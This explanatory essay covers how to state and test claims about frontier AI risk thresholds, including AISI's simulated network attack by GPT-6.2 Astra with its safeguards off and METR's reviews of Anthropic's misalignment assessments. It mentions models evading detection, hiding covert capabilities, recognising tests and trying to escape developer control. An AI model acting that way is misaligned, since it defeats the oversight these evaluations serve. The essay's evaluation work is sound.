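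Many thresholds are vaguer than these. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

### From a risk limit to a success probability

A company could avoid some of this vagueness by first deciding how much harm it would tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The paper recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

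Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will enable a certain kind of attack. It expects ten groups to try each year and believes that its safeguards will stop nine of them. That leaves one group a year, whose whole campaign must have a success probability of at most 0.001. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 complete test campaigns with no successes.

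If the safeguards don't work, all ten groups get through and the limit on the success probability falls to 0.0001. Such failures do happen. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier.

Few evaluators could run a long task 3,000 times. On the same assumptions, if the company instead acted only when the agent succeeded in 10% of test campaigns, it would accept up to a 10% chance of an attack every year.

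### Showing that a model has crossed a threshold

One genuine success without human help proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes much more than a single success. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network AISI has used so far. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated attack, and nobody deliberately planted a way in.

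Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra compromised it in all 11 runs that finished, typically needing 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

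With 12 successes in 12 independent runs, the lower 95% confidence bound on the success probability is 0.05<sup>1/12</sup>, or 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, which gives a bound of 76%. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Even if we count that run as a failure, the bound is still 66%.

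The conditions of the test matter more. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

- Switching off the safeguards was appropriate, because OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model can do. The results therefore don't show how often a user of the public version would succeed, but they are relevant to anyone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards.
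- The starting access changes which probability AISI measured. An agent that starts without the extra access may have to gain it first. If it managed that half the time and then did as well as in the test, it would succeed in about half of its attempts. An attacker who already has such access, perhaps from a stolen password, would face the odds that AISI measured.
- Without defenders, an agent can make noise at no cost. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company, puts GPT-6 Astra's average success at 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

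AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results are strong evidence for the part of the definition about new attacks on hardened targets, but they do not establish the part about many real-world critical systems, because every run used the same simulated network.

Irregular's evaluation also shows how little a negative result can rule out. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but the model later compromised Zero Energy in every run that finished. The two results are compatible, since the targets, starting access and budgets may all have differed. Still, anyone who had treated the first result as a limit on the model's ability would have underestimated what it could do against Zero Energy.

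### Showing that a model has not crossed it

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (its models acting on aims the company did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

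Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Its premises are that a catastrophe would require a certain level of capability and that the model is below that level whatever anyone does with it. The second premise requires an upper bound on the model's best performance, but test scores give only lower bounds. The argument fails if even one untried prompt or scaffold would raise the model to the required level.

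Suppose an agent fails 59 times in a row on each of 20 dangerous tasks. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence that the agent's success probability is at most 5% on all 20 tasks at once. If it were higher on any task, the chance of 59 straight failures on that task alone would be below 5%.

The guarantee covers only that agent on those tasks, not the same model with a better scaffold or a larger budget, or other tasks that attackers may want to do. Even if an agent can do none of 20 tasks drawn at random from a large population, it may be able to do up to 14% of the population, at 95% confidence.

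Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges similar gaps. Its argument about misalignment starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes, that capabilities change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

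#### Safety margins and elicitation

Evaluators can allow for these gaps with a safety margin. They can set the alarm threshold well below the dangerous level, or test the model on easier tasks that any dangerous agent should be able to complete. If the model fails the easier tasks despite serious elicitation, it will probably fail the harder ones too.

This requires tasks that the model fails. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish a bound without more hard tasks. Anthropic has the same problem. An article carried by Webull, an investment platform, reports that the company's most concrete task-based evaluations have begun to saturate, meaning they no longer register improvements, and that Anthropic is less confident than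 before that its models are below the research threshold.

The margin should reflect how much elicitation has raised measured capability in the past. When AISI increased the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, its time horizon estimate for the best models on cybersecurity tasks rose sevenfold. A fourfold margin at the smaller budget would have been too small, even without better prompts or tools. Successors will also use up a fourfold margin in about seven months if new models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest.

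#### Expert judgment

Where tests gave no bound, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not carry out advanced research projects lasting several weeks reliably and without human help. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Its results also fitted the existing trend. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information from Anthropic. For the next model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

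In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. METR found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

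Silence of this kind counts for something if many people have access to the model. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can automate such research, and that if it can, someone would have reported it by now with probability 0.8. Having heard nothing, the assessor should lower the 10% to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

The 0.8 is the weak point, since it is itself a judgment. The figure would be much lower for a model that only the developer's staff can use, or for an ability that people would keep secret if they discovered it.

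Better access makes such judgments more reliable. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state a bound on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

#### When neither claim is justified

Evaluators often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests of Astra that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On that basis, it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted network and tool access, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses. AISI did not publish its Zero Energy results until December.

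METR's verdict on Anthropic's research threshold was more mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

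### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can both average a 5% success rate on a test with 20 dangerous tasks. A generalist has a 5% chance of success on each task, while a specialist always completes one particular task and never completes the others. The table assumes that tries are independent.

| What happens | Relevant summary | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at a random task | Mean | 5% | 5% |
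| One try at the agent's best task | Maximum | 5% | 100% |
| Ten tries at a random task | Mean chance of success within ten tries | 40% | 5% |
| One try at every task | Chance of any success | 64% | 100% |
| Ten tries at every task | Expected number of tasks achieved | 8 | 1 |

The generalist's 40% is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, and 20 × 0.40 gives the 8 tasks in the last row. Neither agent is more dangerous in every row. An attacker who will settle for any of the 20 attacks, and knows what each agent does well, should prefer the specialist. An attacker who wants one particular attack and can keep trying is better off with the generalist, unless the specialist has mastered that attack.

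Retries help the generalist less if a failed try can get the attacker caught and end the campaign. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of doing this, the generalist's chance of success within ten tries at one task falls from 40% to 19%. The specialist still always succeeds at its own task because it never needs a second try.

An evaluator should therefore choose the summary by asking who selects the task and how often they can try:

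- The mean suits threats in which people bring their own aims to the agent and try once, so that nobody selects tasks to fit its strengths. If they can retry, the evaluator should average the chance of success within the number of tries they can afford.
- The maximum suits an attacker with many acceptable targets, such as a criminal gang that needs only one method that works.
- The chance of any success suits cases in which a single success anywhere is intolerable. One example is an agent that might try many ways of escaping its developer's control.
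- If some successes would do far more damage than others, the evaluator should weight them by harm.

For the last case, let *h*<sub>*i*</sub> be the harm from a success at task *i* and *n*<sub>*i*</sub> the number of tries that people are likely to make at it. If each success does the same harm again, the expected harm is

*n*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*<sub>*m*</sub>*p*<sub>*m*</sub>*h*<sub>*m*</sub>.

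Suppose completing one of the 20 tasks would cause 1,000 units of harm and completing any of the others would cause 1 unit. With one try at every task, the generalist's expected harm is 0.05 × 1,019, or about 51 units. The specialist's is 1,000 if it has mastered the worst task and 1 if it has mastered any other. The average success rate is 5% in all three cases.

Expected harm also has a weakness, because it can be the same for a small chance of catastrophe and a steady stream of minor losses. Koessler and colleagues note that other industries more often set risk limits as several pairs of likelihood and severity than as a single expected value. A company could likewise set a separate limit for the most harmful tasks.

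### What averages do well

Estimating an average success rate takes far fewer runs than estimating a maximum. With five runs on each of the 20 tasks, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for the generalist's average, but about 10 points for its success rate on any single task. The highest observed rate is also biased upwards, because the evaluator picks it after seeing the results. The generalist has a 37% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs on at least one task, which would put its highest observed rate at 40% or more when its true maximum is 5%. An evaluator who wants to know the maximum should rerun the most successful tasks and count only the new runs.

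Averages also make it easier to compare models and follow a trend. The maximum reaches 100% once a model masters one task, so it is the same for a model that has mastered one task and a model that has mastered twelve. An average can also rise before any single task gives a clear signal. If a new model's success probability rises from 1% to 5% on each of 20 tasks, ten runs per task will produce about 10 successes in total instead of 2, but the evaluator would still see no success on most tasks.

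If the tasks are a fair sample, the average is also the natural estimate for dangerous tasks that nobody has tested. An attacker can usually choose from more than the 20 tasks in the benchmark. If those 20 are a random sample of 1,000, the best estimate is that the specialist has mastered about 50 of the 1,000.

These are good reasons to publish averages and to start closer testing when they rise, but not to declare a model safe because its average is low. If the tasks are weighted equally, a model that averages *a* over 20 tasks could have a success probability as high as 20*a* on one of them. To be sure from the average alone that no task's success probability exceeds 5%, an evaluator would need an average of at most 0.25%.

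### Stating a threshold claim

A developer or evaluator can set out a claim about a threshold in six steps.

1. Quote the threshold and identify what it depends on: what an agent can do, how much harm it adds, or how fast research is moving. For harm or pace, explain how the success rates connect to it.
2. Describe the threat before running the tests. State who picks the task, how many tries they have, what a failure costs them, and what access and budget they start with. Choose the mean, the maximum, the chance of any success or a harm-weighted sum accordingly.
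3. Say whether the claim is that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence supports neither. For the last case, say in advance what the developer will do.
4. If the claim is that the model has crossed it, give the number of runs, the lower confidence bound and every condition that made success easier than it would be in reality. Identify which parts of the definition the result satisfies.
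5. If the claim is that the model has not crossed it, give the upper confidence bound for the tested agent. Then give separate allowances for better elicitation, for untested tasks and for retries that keep earlier progress, with the reason for the size of each.
6. Name the judgments that the claim depends on, who made them, and what evidence they saw but could not publish. Add an expiry date and the results that would lead the developer to withdraw the claim.

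For Zero Energy, the claim might read: "With its safeguards off, extra starting access and no defenders to stop it, GPT-6.2 Astra has at least a 78% probability of compromising this hardened network, at 95% confidence and a median cost of $168. This result supports the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold on new attacks against hardened targets. It does not measure success against an actively defended network or from the intended starting access."

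An honest claim about Mythos 5 would have to be weaker: "Our 38 tasks do not give an upper bound. Based on the trend and the errors we saw, we think the model is likely unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks."
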